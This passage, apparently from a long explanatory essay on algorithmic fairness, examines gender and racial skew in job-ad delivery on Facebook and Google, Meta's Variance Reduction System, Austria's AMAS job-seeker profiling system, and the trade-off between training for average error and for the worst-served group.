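The remaining explanation was competition from other advertisers. Lambrecht and Tucker collected Facebook's suggested bids for each age group and sex in each country. The suggested bid was about 5 cents higher for women, compared with an overall average of 45 cents, and the premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44. The STEM website paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, a little over 12 cents, as one would expect if the ad kept losing the expensive auctions, as in the worked example.

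Advertisers have a commercial reason to pay more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women control $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that US consumers spend each year. They also examined campaigns by an online retailer of goods such as picture frames and coat racks. Women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts, so a woman's click was worth more to the retailer.

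The pattern also appeared on other platforms. In a US test on Google's display network, 51% of views came from men, 36% from women and the rest from people of unknown gender, although women again clicked more often. Men also got more views on Twitter and Instagram, but on Instagram they clicked more often than women, so price may not have been the only cause there.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive because they could not observe the auctions. The 5-cent premium is about 12% of the average suggested bid, which looks small compared with a 28% gap in views. It could still explain the gap if competition for women was especially strong at the low prices the website was willing to pay, but the data don't show whether it was.

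An advertiser who noticed the imbalance might try to fix it by running separate campaigns for men and women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook refused to approve the ad, because federal employment law bars advertisers from excluding either sex from a job ad. The rule is meant to prevent discrimination, but here it also kept them from correcting an imbalance that the auction had produced.

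The case also weakens an economic argument, associated with Gary Becker, that competition tends to limit discrimination. If most employers avoid a group of workers, a firm that hires from that group can do so more cheaply and gain an advantage. But in advertising, the group that misses out costs more to reach, so an advertiser who insists on reaching it pays more. Publishing the algorithm would not have revealed the problem because, as Lambrecht and Tucker point out, a regulator would have found only code for keeping advertisers' costs low.

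### Why mechanics and preschool teachers get opposite audiences

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation more directly in *Discrimination through optimization*. They ran the same Facebook ad with daily budgets of between $1 and $50. The audience was more than 55% male at very low budgets and less than 45% male at high budgets. Since only the budget changed, this is good evidence that price affects who sees an ad.

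But the higher price of reaching women pushes every ad towards men, so it cannot explain why some ads go mostly to women. To study the effect of an ad's content, Ali and colleagues developed what researchers now call the paired-ad method. They ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all of them faced the same competition from other advertisers. Any difference in who saw the ads had to come from the ads themselves and how Facebook handled them.

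The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job this way, with five different images for each. The audience for the lumber job ads was 90% male, while the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% female. The audiences also differed by race. Facebook does not report viewers' race to advertisers, so the researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records in which Black and White voters lived in different areas, then inferred viewers' race from their locations. Three-quarters of the people who saw the taxi driver ads were Black, compared with 28% for the lumber ads.

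The second cause is predicted relevance, which enters the auction through the estimated action rate. In the worked example, suppose Meta predicts that 1% of men but only 0.2% of women will click on an ad for mechanics. The ad still wins 500 auctions for men, but only 67 for women, so its audience is 88% male. If the predictions are reversed for a preschool teaching job, the ad gets 100 views from men and 333 from women, so its audience is 77% female. The price premium for reaching women is the same in both cases, but in the second the difference in predictions outweighs it.

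Ali and colleagues found that the skew did not come mainly from predictions Facebook formed by watching how people responded to each ad. It was present from the start, before many people had seen the ads. When the researchers swapped the images of a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women had not noticeably changed how often they clicked.

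They then made stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but a computer could still read the picture. In a test on all US users, the audience was about 60% male for the masculine images and 45% male for the feminine ones. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook must have classified the images automatically.

Later tests in other countries produced similar results for job ads. According to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, the campaign group Global Witness found in 2023 that ads for mechanics in six countries went to audiences that were 91% male. Turner's *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads* describes an earlier British test in which men made up 96% of the audience for a mechanic's job ad and women made up 95% of the audience for a nursery nurse's.

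In a reply that Global Witness published, Facebook defended itself by saying that it tries to show people the ads they will be most interested in. This is a reasonable aim for most advertising. Few people would object to Ali and colleagues' ad for a list of country albums going mainly to White users and their hip-hop ad mainly to Black users. Even for jobs, an employer with a small budget may get more applicants if the ad goes to people who are likely to respond.

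A predicted click is a loose proxy for interest in a job and a looser one for the ability to do it. A woman who would make a good mechanic may get a low estimate because few women clicked on similar ads before. If she never sees the ad, she cannot show that the estimate was wrong. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, Piotr Sapiezynski, one of Ali's co-authors, calls the mechanism "inherently conservative" because it predicts that the past will repeat itself. The STEM test gives this objection some support, since women saw the ad less often than men despite being more likely to click.

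### The US settlement and the Variance Reduction System

Facebook first responded to complaints in the United States by restricting targeting. In a 2019 settlement, it agreed to stop advertisers from selecting people by age, gender or postcode for housing, employment and credit ads. These restrictions did not address how Facebook delivered ads, so an ad aimed at everyone could still reach a skewed audience.

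In 2022, Meta and the US Department of Justice reached a settlement that did cover delivery. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads, and later extended it voluntarily to employment and credit. The system compares two shares for each group:

- The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads seen in the past 30 days by people who fit the advertiser's targeting.
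- The delivery ratio is the group's share of the views of this particular ad.

The settlement defines variance as half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex and an ad's audience is 60% male, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. This is the share of views that would have to move from men to women for the ad to match the eligible ratio. Meta calculates the variance separately for gender and for race, and it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

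Once an ad is running, the VRS measures its variance at intervals and scales the bid for a user up or down to bring the shares closer to the target. Of the housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a gender variance of no more than 10%, and 81% must meet the same limit for race. An outside reviewer, whom Meta proposes and pays with the department's consent, checks the figures using summary data from Meta but gets no information about what the ads cost.

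### Levelling down

The variance formula measures only the gap between groups, so a platform can satisfy it by levelling down, or making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The next table shows four ways to deliver the job ad from the worked example.

| How the platform buys views | Men | Women | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many clicks as possible | 500 | 333 | 833 | $2.08 |
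| Equal spending on each sex | 456 | 373 | 829 | $2.08 |
| Equal views, same budget | 408 | 408 | 816 | $2.08 |
| Men's views cut to match women's | 333 | 333 | 666 | $1.39 |

The last two rows both have a variance of zero, but only the first of them helps any women. In that row, women get 75 more views and the employer gets 17 fewer overall, a loss of 2%. This loss is much smaller than the one from equal coverage in the cost-per-head example at the start, because many women here are cheap to reach, whereas everyone in that example's expensive group cost the same.

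The usual objection to levelling down is that it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. This applies fully to an ad for career information, since a woman gains nothing when fewer men receive it. It applies less clearly to an ad for a single job vacancy. If fewer men apply, each woman who applies has a better chance, so showing the ad to fewer men could help women even if no more women see it. However, the women who never see the ad still gain nothing, and the employer has fewer applicants to choose from.

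Imana and colleagues cite simulations by Baumann and others in which fairness rules for ad delivery led to levelling down unless the rules also stopped the total number of views from falling. The 2022 settlement contains no such condition. Adding one would rule out the last row of the table, but also the equal-views row, which loses a few views too. Requiring the disadvantaged group's own views to rise would rule out the last row but allow the equal-views row.

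Imana and colleagues identify two other weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The settlement counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced by gender. It also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. Using 32,867 political ads as a stand-in, they calculate that a platform allowed to miss the target for 19% of ads could exempt 79% of all views by choosing the largest ads. They say the terms permit this but offer no evidence that Meta does it.

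### What the VRS did in practice

To measure the system's effect, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches on the VRS, and left the other unlabelled. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because an unlabelled housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, with an audience drawn equally from Black and White men and women in North Carolina.

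The VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests for race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. In the 18 tests for gender, variance was already below 5% in 15 without the VRS, so the system had little to correct. The researchers had to estimate Meta's target from the average audience of the VRS ads, which makes those ads look somewhat closer to the target than they may have been, but the change for race is too large and consistent for this to explain it.

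On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Since the advertisers' budgets stayed the same, advertisers and users bore the burden of the correction, and there was no sign that Meta absorbed it.

To find out who lost views, Imana and colleagues examined the hair product ad, which Facebook would normally show mostly to Black women. In four of six tests, both groups saw less of the ad when the VRS was on. In another, one group lost many views without a matching gain for the other. After publication, the researchers corrected an error in the figures for men, which did not change the conclusion. Six tests of one ad cannot establish how often levelling down happens, but they show that it occurs in practice as well as in simulations.

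Meta appears to apply a weaker correction to employment and credit ads than to housing ads, and the settlement sets no targets for them. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again, labelling it as an employment or credit ad. Without the VRS, 60–65% of its audience was Black. The housing label brought this down to 43–44%, close to the target, but the employment and credit labels only brought it down to 55–60%. This test covered race only, so it is still largely unknown how much the VRS helps women who might want to see an ad for a mechanic's job.

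### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the large majority of 36 comparisons with a single VRS campaign, the split budget reached more people in every group and cost less per person. This suggests that much of the cost of the VRS comes from how Meta designed it and isn't necessary to achieve balance.

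Splitting the budget equally does not guarantee equal views, as the second row of the table shows. US employers also cannot use this method themselves, because they may not target job ads by gender. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could do it for them, since Meta already estimates users' characteristics for the VRS and automatically divides budgets between campaigns for other purposes.

An advertiser that splits its budget between men and women also never reaches people whose gender the platform does not know. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and does not let advertisers target the unknown group on its own. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) note in *Into the Unknown* that people in this group are more likely to be poor or non-binary, which matters for a public service that is supposed to reach everyone.

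The researchers worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for people starting businesses, a type of public-service ad that the targeting ban does not cover. The agency wanted equal numbers of men and women to see its ads on Google Search, and ran two campaigns that differed only in their objective. In the campaign that maximised clicks, men made up 55.0% of the viewers whose gender Google had labelled. In the campaign that maximised conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links within the agency's website, men made up 48.6%. The choice of objective may have influenced the balance, because men clicked on the ads more often, while women were slightly more likely to use the site afterwards.

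Corpus and Koenecke then attached the unknown group to each sex in turn. For part of the time they ran one campaign for women only and another for men and unknown users. For the rest they ran one for men only and another for women and unknown users. The results for the click campaign show the trade-off:

| Who each campaign targeted | Men's share of spending | Men's share of views |
|---|---|---|
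| Everyone | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| One sex plus unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| One sex only | 49.9% | 52.2% |

The single-sex campaigns split the money equally, but men still got more of the views because women cost more to reach. These campaigns also cost the most per view. Including unknown users lowered the cost and narrowed the price gap between men and women, but men's share of views barely changed, falling from 55.0% to 54.7%, which is well within the margin of error. In the conversions campaign, including unknown users raised men's share from 48.6% to 49.4%, while targeting one sex at a time raised it past an even split to 52.6%.

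Corpus and Koenecke describe the version with unknown users as a middle ground between cost and balance. In the click campaign, that description is fair for the spending but seems generous for the views. Splitting budgets was cheaper than the VRS in Imana and colleagues' tests, but Corpus and Koenecke's results show that it still costs more than leaving delivery alone.

### The Dutch and French decisions

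On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch Facebook users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Indirect discrimination is roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact and does not require intent. The women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the complaint with Global Witness, whose test ads were used as evidence.

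The complainants did not have to show how the algorithm worked. According to their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute decided that the tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it. This makes the company that has the data responsible for investigating. Unlike the US settlement, this duty has no numerical target, so it is harder to tell when Meta has met it.

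France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, finding indirect discrimination based on sex, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report on its measures. Meta said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its options, according to LexisNexis' article of the same title.

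In the Dutch case, Meta had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (16 October 2026), Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann said that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, location and interests, to decide who sees which ads. The complainants' tests had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Bannor called the ruling a precedent for holding large technology companies to national equality law. The article, published a year after the French ruling and 20 months after the Dutch one, mentions no change to Meta's algorithm in response to either.

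## Job-seeker profiling and the people least likely to find work

Public employment services decide which unemployed people get training, subsidised jobs or extra advice. If a government rewards these services for the number of people who find work afterwards, they have a reason to choose people who would have found work anyway. Economists call it cream skimming when a service favours the people who are easiest or cheapest to serve because they improve the measured result. This was a concern in the United States long before employment services used algorithms, and research on it can help us judge AMAS, a profiling system that Austria's employment service developed in the late 2010s.

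### Cream skimming in US job training

From 1982, the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) funded more than 600 local centres, which offered people on low incomes classroom courses, subsidised on-the-job training and help with finding work. Under the incentive system described in Heckman, Heinrich and Smith's *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), officials recorded how many of a centre's trainees had a job when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and how much the employed ones earned. A centre that did well on these measures could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget.

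The law told centres to serve "those who can benefit from, and are most in need of, such opportunities". The reward measured neither benefit nor need. A trainee's benefit is a difference:

Benefit = outcome with training − outcome without training

The reward depended only on the first term. Suppose training raises one person's chance of a job from 88% to 90%, and another's from 20% to 50%. The second person gains fifteen times as much, but enrolling the first does more for the centre's placement rate. Officials had practical reasons for leaving out the second term. Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without training, and estimating it takes years, while managers need feedback within months. The federal government reduced the incentive to favour people like the first by supplying a formula for adjusting each centre's targets to its trainees and the local economy.

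Whether cream skimming wastes money depends on who gains most from training. If everyone gains equally, choosing the most employable applicants disadvantages the others but does not reduce the total gain. An experiment at 16 of the centres made it possible to check who gained most. Researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that could not use it for 18 months.

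In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) sorted the participants into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as education, race and recent work. To test whether the official measures were good proxies for benefit, they compared each subgroup's results on those measures with its gain from the programme. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in gains, and on some measures the subgroups with better results tended to gain less. Among women, subgroups whose average hourly wage on leaving was a dollar higher gained about $578 less over 18 months, though this estimate is imprecise. Employment rates were a somewhat better guide for men. Of six other studies that Heckman and colleagues review, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results.

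One reason may be that good training often leads people to take further training. They earn less while they study, so successful trainees can look like failures after 13 weeks.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that cream skimming was very wasteful. Women on welfare gained about $3,600 in earnings over 30 months, while other women had no measurable gain, so a centre that avoided welfare recipients would have passed over people who benefited more. But few of the differences between subgroups were statistically significant, and among men, those who already had a job when they applied had the largest early gains.

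Heckman and colleagues also compared the whole range of earnings in the two groups, assuming that training does not change how people rank by earnings. On that assumption, the lowest-earning fifth of women earned nothing in the first 18 months with or without the programme, and nearly all the other women gained roughly $800 each. Turning away a less employable woman in favour of a more employable one would therefore have reduced the total gain only slightly, but the woman turned away would have missed out on her $800.

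This result offers some support for spending less on people who have almost no prospect of work. However, the lowest fifth is defined by later earnings, which a caseworker cannot know in advance.

It is also unclear how much cream skimming took place. At one centre that kept records on every applicant over two years, caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants. Rewards went into the centre's budget rather than employees' pay, so staff may have felt free to help the people who seemed worst off. One centre out of 600 cannot represent the rest, but it shows that staff do not always follow an incentive. Caseworkers have less room to act on this kind of sympathy when a system calculates everyone's prospects in the same way and recommends support accordingly.

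### How AMAS sorted job seekers

In October 2018, Austria's public employment service (AMS) announced a system of this kind, the labour market opportunities assistance system (AMAS). Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reconstructed its design from official documents in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. AMAS estimated the probability that a job seeker would have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within 7 months, and the probability that they would have at least 180 days within 24 months. It used these two probabilities to assign each person to a group.

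| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least a 66% chance of 90 days' work within 7 months | Less, since these people would probably find work without it |
| B | Everyone else | The main share of training and other programmes |
| C | At most a 25% chance of 180 days' work within 24 months | Less from the AMS, with supervision by an outside organisation |

AMAS differed from ordinary cream-skimming because it also directed support away from the people with the best prospects. The agency reasoned that expensive programmes did little to improve the chances of either group A or group C, so the money would achieve more in group B. Group C would still have lost out for the familiar reason that the agency expected spending on its members to add little to the number of people in work.

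The predictions came from logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a coefficient for each of a person's characteristics and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs included gender, age, citizenship, education, health, occupation, work history and the state of the local labour market. There were 96 models, one for each combination of the two outcomes, four types of employment record and twelve points in a spell of unemployment. The agency released only two of them, according to *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019).

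A published model for the 7-month outcome had negative coefficients for women, people with health impairments, people over 30 and citizens of non-EU countries. It made a further deduction for care responsibilities, but only for women.

The coefficient for women was −0.14, which multiplies the odds of finding work by 0.87. Its effect on a woman's support would have depended on which threshold she was near. A man with a 68% chance of short-term work is in group A. A woman who matches him on every other input has a 65% chance, so she falls into group B and qualifies for more help. A man with a 27% chance of long-term work is in group B. If the long-term model had the same coefficient, a matching woman would have a 24% chance, fall into group C and lose help. The coefficient would therefore do the most harm to women who already have other disadvantages.

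### The agency's defence

The AMS argued that the coefficients captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If employers treat women worse, an accurate forecast of women's chances has to be lower. The AMS's president justified the care variable in the same way, saying that care responsibilities had hardly any measurable effect on men's prospects. This argument has some merit, because near the 66% threshold a model that ignored discrimination would overestimate some women's chances and deny them support.

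But even when a forecast is accurate, an agency still has to decide how to use it. If employers discriminate against a group, the agency could equally treat its members' low chances of finding work as a reason to give them more help. AMAS used the forecast to reduce help for people with the lowest chances, who were placed in group C, so worse discrimination would have put more of its victims in that group. Allhutter and colleagues report that a high proportion of refugees were already in group C. They also warn of a feedback loop in which people in group C get less help and find less work, which lowers the scores of similar people when the agency updates the models.

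Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, gave other reasons for thinking the system would not harm women. The agency had committed to spending half its resources on women, women were underrepresented in group C, and caseworkers could overrule the classification. These are better arguments than the appeal to reality because they concern who would get support. However, Allhutter and colleagues note that a policy of equal funding for men and women, which the agency had cited as a safeguard, had recently ended.

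The agency also pointed to the system's precision. Of the people whom the models placed in group A, 80 to 84% found short-term work, and of those in group C, 81 to 91% did not find long-term work. Precision does not show how many people a model should have placed in a group but did not, and the agency gave no figures for group B. It also said it had chosen the thresholds so that errors would be concentrated in group B, where no one would lose support because of a mistake.

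### Who pays for each kind of error

Researchers later rebuilt the model for young adults from its published coefficients and applied it to people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. The data covered 678 people, and the researchers used 30% of them for the test. Young adults could not be assigned to group C, so the model only had to separate group A from group B. It classified 67% of people correctly.

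The model's two possible mistakes harm different parties. If it puts someone in group B who would have found work anyway, the agency pays for unnecessary support. If it puts someone in group A who then fails to find work, that person misses support they needed. This assumes that anyone who finds a job did not need help, which is a simplification. An accuracy figure adds both kinds of mistake together. Raising the 66% threshold would mean that fewer job seekers miss support they need, but the agency would spend more on unnecessary support.

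In Vienna, most of the model's mistakes would have cost the agency money, because it recognised only 15% of the people who found work and the other 85% would have qualified for support. Of the people who did not find work, it wrongly put 7% in group A. Group A was still unreliable, since half the people in it did not find work. The agency's own documentation gave that figure as 27%.

In this sample, women would have lost support because high scores put them in group A, whereas critics had feared that low scores would put them in group C. Young women found work more often than young men, by 9 percentage points, and the model exaggerated this difference. The reported figures imply that it put about 21% of women in group A but only about 2% of men. Among people who did not find work, women were 19 points more likely than men to be wrongly put in group A.

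This is compatible with a negative coefficient for women, because the coefficient compares women and men who are alike in every other input. The young women presumably had other characteristics, such as better education or work records, that outweighed it. When the researchers trained a new model on the Viennese data, the gap in who was placed in group A grew to 30 points, so the gap was not specific to the published coefficients. Using separate thresholds for men and women reduced the original model's gap from 19 points to 2, with some loss of accuracy.

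The evidence on gender is limited, however. The reported rates imply that only about ten people in the test were wrongly placed in group A, nearly all of them women. The AMS had also said that people under 25 would get full support whatever their group, in which case these mistakes would not have reduced their support. The evaluation is more useful as a warning that one cannot tell whom a model will disadvantage from the signs of its coefficients alone.

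### Why a predicted outcome is not the benefit of help

Even a more accurate version of AMAS would have predicted who would find work, when the agency needed to know whom its help would benefit. Similarly, the health risk score predicted spending, when hospitals cared about illness. The benefit of the agency's help is the difference between a job-seeker's outcome with it and without it, and only one of those outcomes ever happens.

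Suppose an agency has 100 places on a training course and four types of job seeker, with 100 people of each type. The figures in the table are invented.

| Type of job seeker | In work without the course | In work with the course | Extra people in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong recent work record | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| Average work record | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Outdated skills | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Serious illness | 10 | 11 | 1 |

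A centre paid by the number of placements would choose the first type, because it could report that 82 of its 100 trainees had jobs. A rule like Austria's would select the second, and an agency that put the highest risk first would choose the fourth. None of these rules selects people with outdated skills, although the course helps them by far the most.

With different numbers, any of the rules could be best. If the course helped people with average records most, the Austrian rule would be. But we can't tell which numbers are true from a prediction of who will find work. Such a model gives similar predictions for people with outdated skills and people who are seriously ill, because both have a low chance of finding work, yet the course helps one group twenty times as much as the other.

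Judged by need, the people who are ill arguably have the strongest claim on the agency, though the table suggests that they need something other than this course, such as treatment or a job with shorter hours. Ranking people by risk, need or benefit can put a different person first each time, and an agency that has only a risk score has to guess at their need and likely benefit.

Risk scores used in this way also have the flaw of reflecting the effects of past support. AMAS was trained on the records of people who had already received whatever support caseworkers chose to give them. If one type of job seeker did well only because of the courses they took, the model will give similar people high scores. The agency might then put them in group A and withdraw those courses. Other people may have low scores because the agency used to send people like them on courses that did not work.

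### Allocating support by its estimated effect

The alternative is to estimate the effect of each programme on each person and allocate places accordingly. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, simulated this with Swiss records from 2003, when caseworkers assigned people at their own discretion. They compared people who had similar records but attended different programmes, or none, to estimate how much each programme changed a person's risk of being unemployed for a year. On average, vocational training and computer courses each reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points, while job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points.

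The simulation covered 32,148 people and compared two rules for who should choose first. The Austrian-style rule began with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk. The other followed the employment service in Flanders, Belgium, which uses risk scores to contact those at highest risk first. The table shows the results when each person got the available programme with the best estimated effect for them. Before the simulated changes, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

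| Places available | Who goes first | Long-term unemployment | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2003 | Highest risk | 38.6% | 3.2 points |
| Same as in 2003 | Middle risk | 38.6% | 3.4 points |
| Five times as many | Highest risk | 34.6% | 0.9 points |
| Five times as many | Middle risk | 34.6% | 1.2 points |

In the simulation, the Austrian-style rule reduced support for the people with the worst prospects and was no more efficient, although efficiency was the agency's reason for adopting it. It also left a slightly larger gap between women and men. The differences between the two rules are small, so the simulation does not show that the Austrian rule would have done great damage.

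Matching people to the right programme had a much larger effect than choosing who went first. Compared with random assignment, matching reduced long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points with the original number of places and 3.7 points with five times as many.

Zezulka and Genin also tried making the risk scores "fair". One version required the model to identify the same share of future long-term unemployed people among women as among men. This lowered women's scores relative to men's, so fewer women got places in the effective programmes. With the original number of places, given to the people at highest risk first, the gender gap in long-term unemployment was 4.1 points, compared with 3.2 using the uncorrected scores. The Vienna evaluation measured only predictions, so it does not show whether its separate thresholds would have had a similar effect on outcomes.

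These estimates are valid only if the records contain everything that influenced both a caseworker's choice and a person's chances of work. If caseworkers sent the most motivated people on computer courses, part of the 11 points is due to motivation. The simulation also treats each person's estimated effects as exact. Choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to favour those that are too high, so the gain of 1.5 points is probably overstated. A course that works by putting its graduates ahead of other applicants would also help less if five times as many people took it.

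An agency could get better estimates by assigning some places at random, as the JTPA experiment did. This would mean refusing help to some people who might need it, but an agency with too few places has to refuse some people anyway.

### Looking for the worst-off

An agency may prefer to help the people in greatest need even when others would gain more. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies how well prediction serves this aim, measuring a system's value as the share of the worst-off people it selects for a closer look. Under this objective, the low forecast that placed someone in AMAS's group C would instead give them priority.

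One model, trained on German employment records, predicted how long a newly registered job seeker would stay unemployed. It explained 15% of the variation, which is typical of such systems. About 15% of cases lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. If the employment agency looked closely at the 10% of job seekers with the longest predicted unemployment, it would find 28% of these cases. If it looked at 25%, it would find 56%. To find three-quarters, it would have to look at around 40%.

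An agency with money to spend could therefore either improve the model or see more people. The researchers compare the two with a ratio:

Prediction-access ratio = extra worst-off people found by seeing more job seekers ÷ extra found by improving the predictions

If seeing more people and improving the predictions cost the same, a ratio above 1 favours seeing more people. In a simplified mathematical model where the worst-off group is between 3% and 50% of the population, the ratio is at least 1 whenever the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation and the agency can see no more people than there are in that group. Improving the predictions is the better choice when they explain almost none or almost all of the variation. The German data showed broadly the same pattern. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper did nearly as well as the complex model, finding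 between 1% and 8% fewer of the worst-off.

The answer changes if one improvement is much cheaper than the other. The method also treats it as harmless to select someone who turns out not to need help, and it counts the people found whether or not the agency can help them. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap by including the quality of the help among the things an agency can invest in. It argues that the best investment depends on an agency's present circumstances, so each agency has to calculate it from its own data.

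Allhutter and colleagues found that Austrian officials first presented AMAS as a way to serve more job seekers on a stagnant budget, and that the responsible ministry later hoped it would save staff and money. The German results suggest that if an agency cuts the number of people it can see, a slightly better model is unlikely to make up for the loss.

### From the 2020 ban to the 2025 ruling

The AMS began testing AMAS in November 2018 and later planned to introduce it nationwide at the start of 2021. In August 2020, Austria's Data Protection Authority stopped the project. It said the AMS had no adequate legal basis for processing the data and that the system amounted to prohibited profiling.

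The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled in its favour that December. The authority then appealed to a higher court, which overturned the ruling and ordered a new review. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court again sided with the AMS on 1 September 2025. The court found that AMAS did not breach the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because advisers kept full control over decisions and could use other information to override the system. It did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

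The ruling concerned data protection and did not settle whether AMAS discriminated against women or disabled people. The advisers' discretion might matter much less in a discrimination case. Catherine Barnard, a specialist in discrimination law at Cambridge, had told Kayser-Bril that this discretion "would be no defense", because EU law prohibits both direct and indirect discrimination.

AMAS is not in use, and it was already out of use at the time of the judgment, which Eurofound describes as supporting the tool's "continued use". The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the 2020 order also banned storing the data, so the AMS had to delete everything it had developed. Kopf put the loss at about €2.5 million. He said that the agency would not revive the system, and that anyone building one today would probably use AI instead of regression.

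## Experiments on training for average error and for the worst-served group

A system can serve a small group badly even with correct records and equal costs, because the group's errors hardly affect the average. To isolate this cause, researchers train the same kind of model on the same data, once to minimise average error and once to minimise worst-group error, which is the error of whichever group the model serves worst.

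### How a small group drops out of the average

The average error is the sum of each group's error multiplied by its share of the data. In the simplest case, a system has to use one number, x, for everybody. The right number is 0 for group A, which makes up 90% of people, and 1 for group B, which makes up the other 10%. If the error is the squared distance from the right number, then:

Average error = 0.9x² + 0.1(1 − x)²

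The average error is lowest where its slope is zero, so 1.8x − 0.2(1 − x) = 0 and x = 0.1. The error is then 0.01 in A and 0.81 in B, and the average is 0.09. Raising x slightly would help each member of B nine times as much as it would hurt each member of A, but A has nine times as many members, so the effects cancel.

The worst-group error is lowest at x = 0.5, where both groups have an error of 0.25. The average error rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Levelling down cannot lower the worst-group error, because making A worse off lowers it only if B's error also falls as a result.

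Group B does even worse if the error is the plain distance instead of its square. The average error is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which is lowest at x = 0. B has no influence on the answer, and the same is true of any group that makes up less than half of the data.

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) connect the worst-group objective to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by how well off its worst-off group is. They acknowledge that the objective inherits the criticisms of Rawls, including that he was too averse to risk. A developer could compromise by counting each member of B three times. The best number is then 0.25, which reduces the error in B from 0.81 to 0.56 and raises the average only from 0.09 to 0.11. Going the rest of the way to 0.5 raises the average much more.

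### When the two objectives agree

The conflict disappears if the model can tell the groups apart and has enough data to learn what is right for each. It can then use 0 for A and 1 for B, and both objectives reach zero. The next table also includes an intermediate case, where a feature in the inputs indicates the correct group 90% of the time.

| What the inputs reveal | Objective | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
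|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Average | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Nothing | Worst group | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A clue that is 90% reliable | Average | 0.025 | 0.323 | 0.055 |
| A clue that is 90% reliable | Worst group | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Each person's group | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The clue helps B under both objectives, and with it, choosing the worst-group objective raises average error by only 0.035 instead of 0.16. Better inputs can therefore provide some of the improvement that people might expect from a fairer objective.

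*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) works out an idealised case in which a misleading feature points to the right answer in one group and the wrong answer in another. The best single classifier has to ignore that feature and is wrong about 16% of the time, while separate classifiers for the two groups would be wrong about 1% of the time. This improvement depends on picking the right classifier for each new case.

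### When badly served users leave

So far the groups' shares have been fixed, but people can stop using a service that works badly for them. Hashimoto and colleagues modelled what happens if the developer then retrains the system on data from the remaining users. Their update rule for each group is:

Users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

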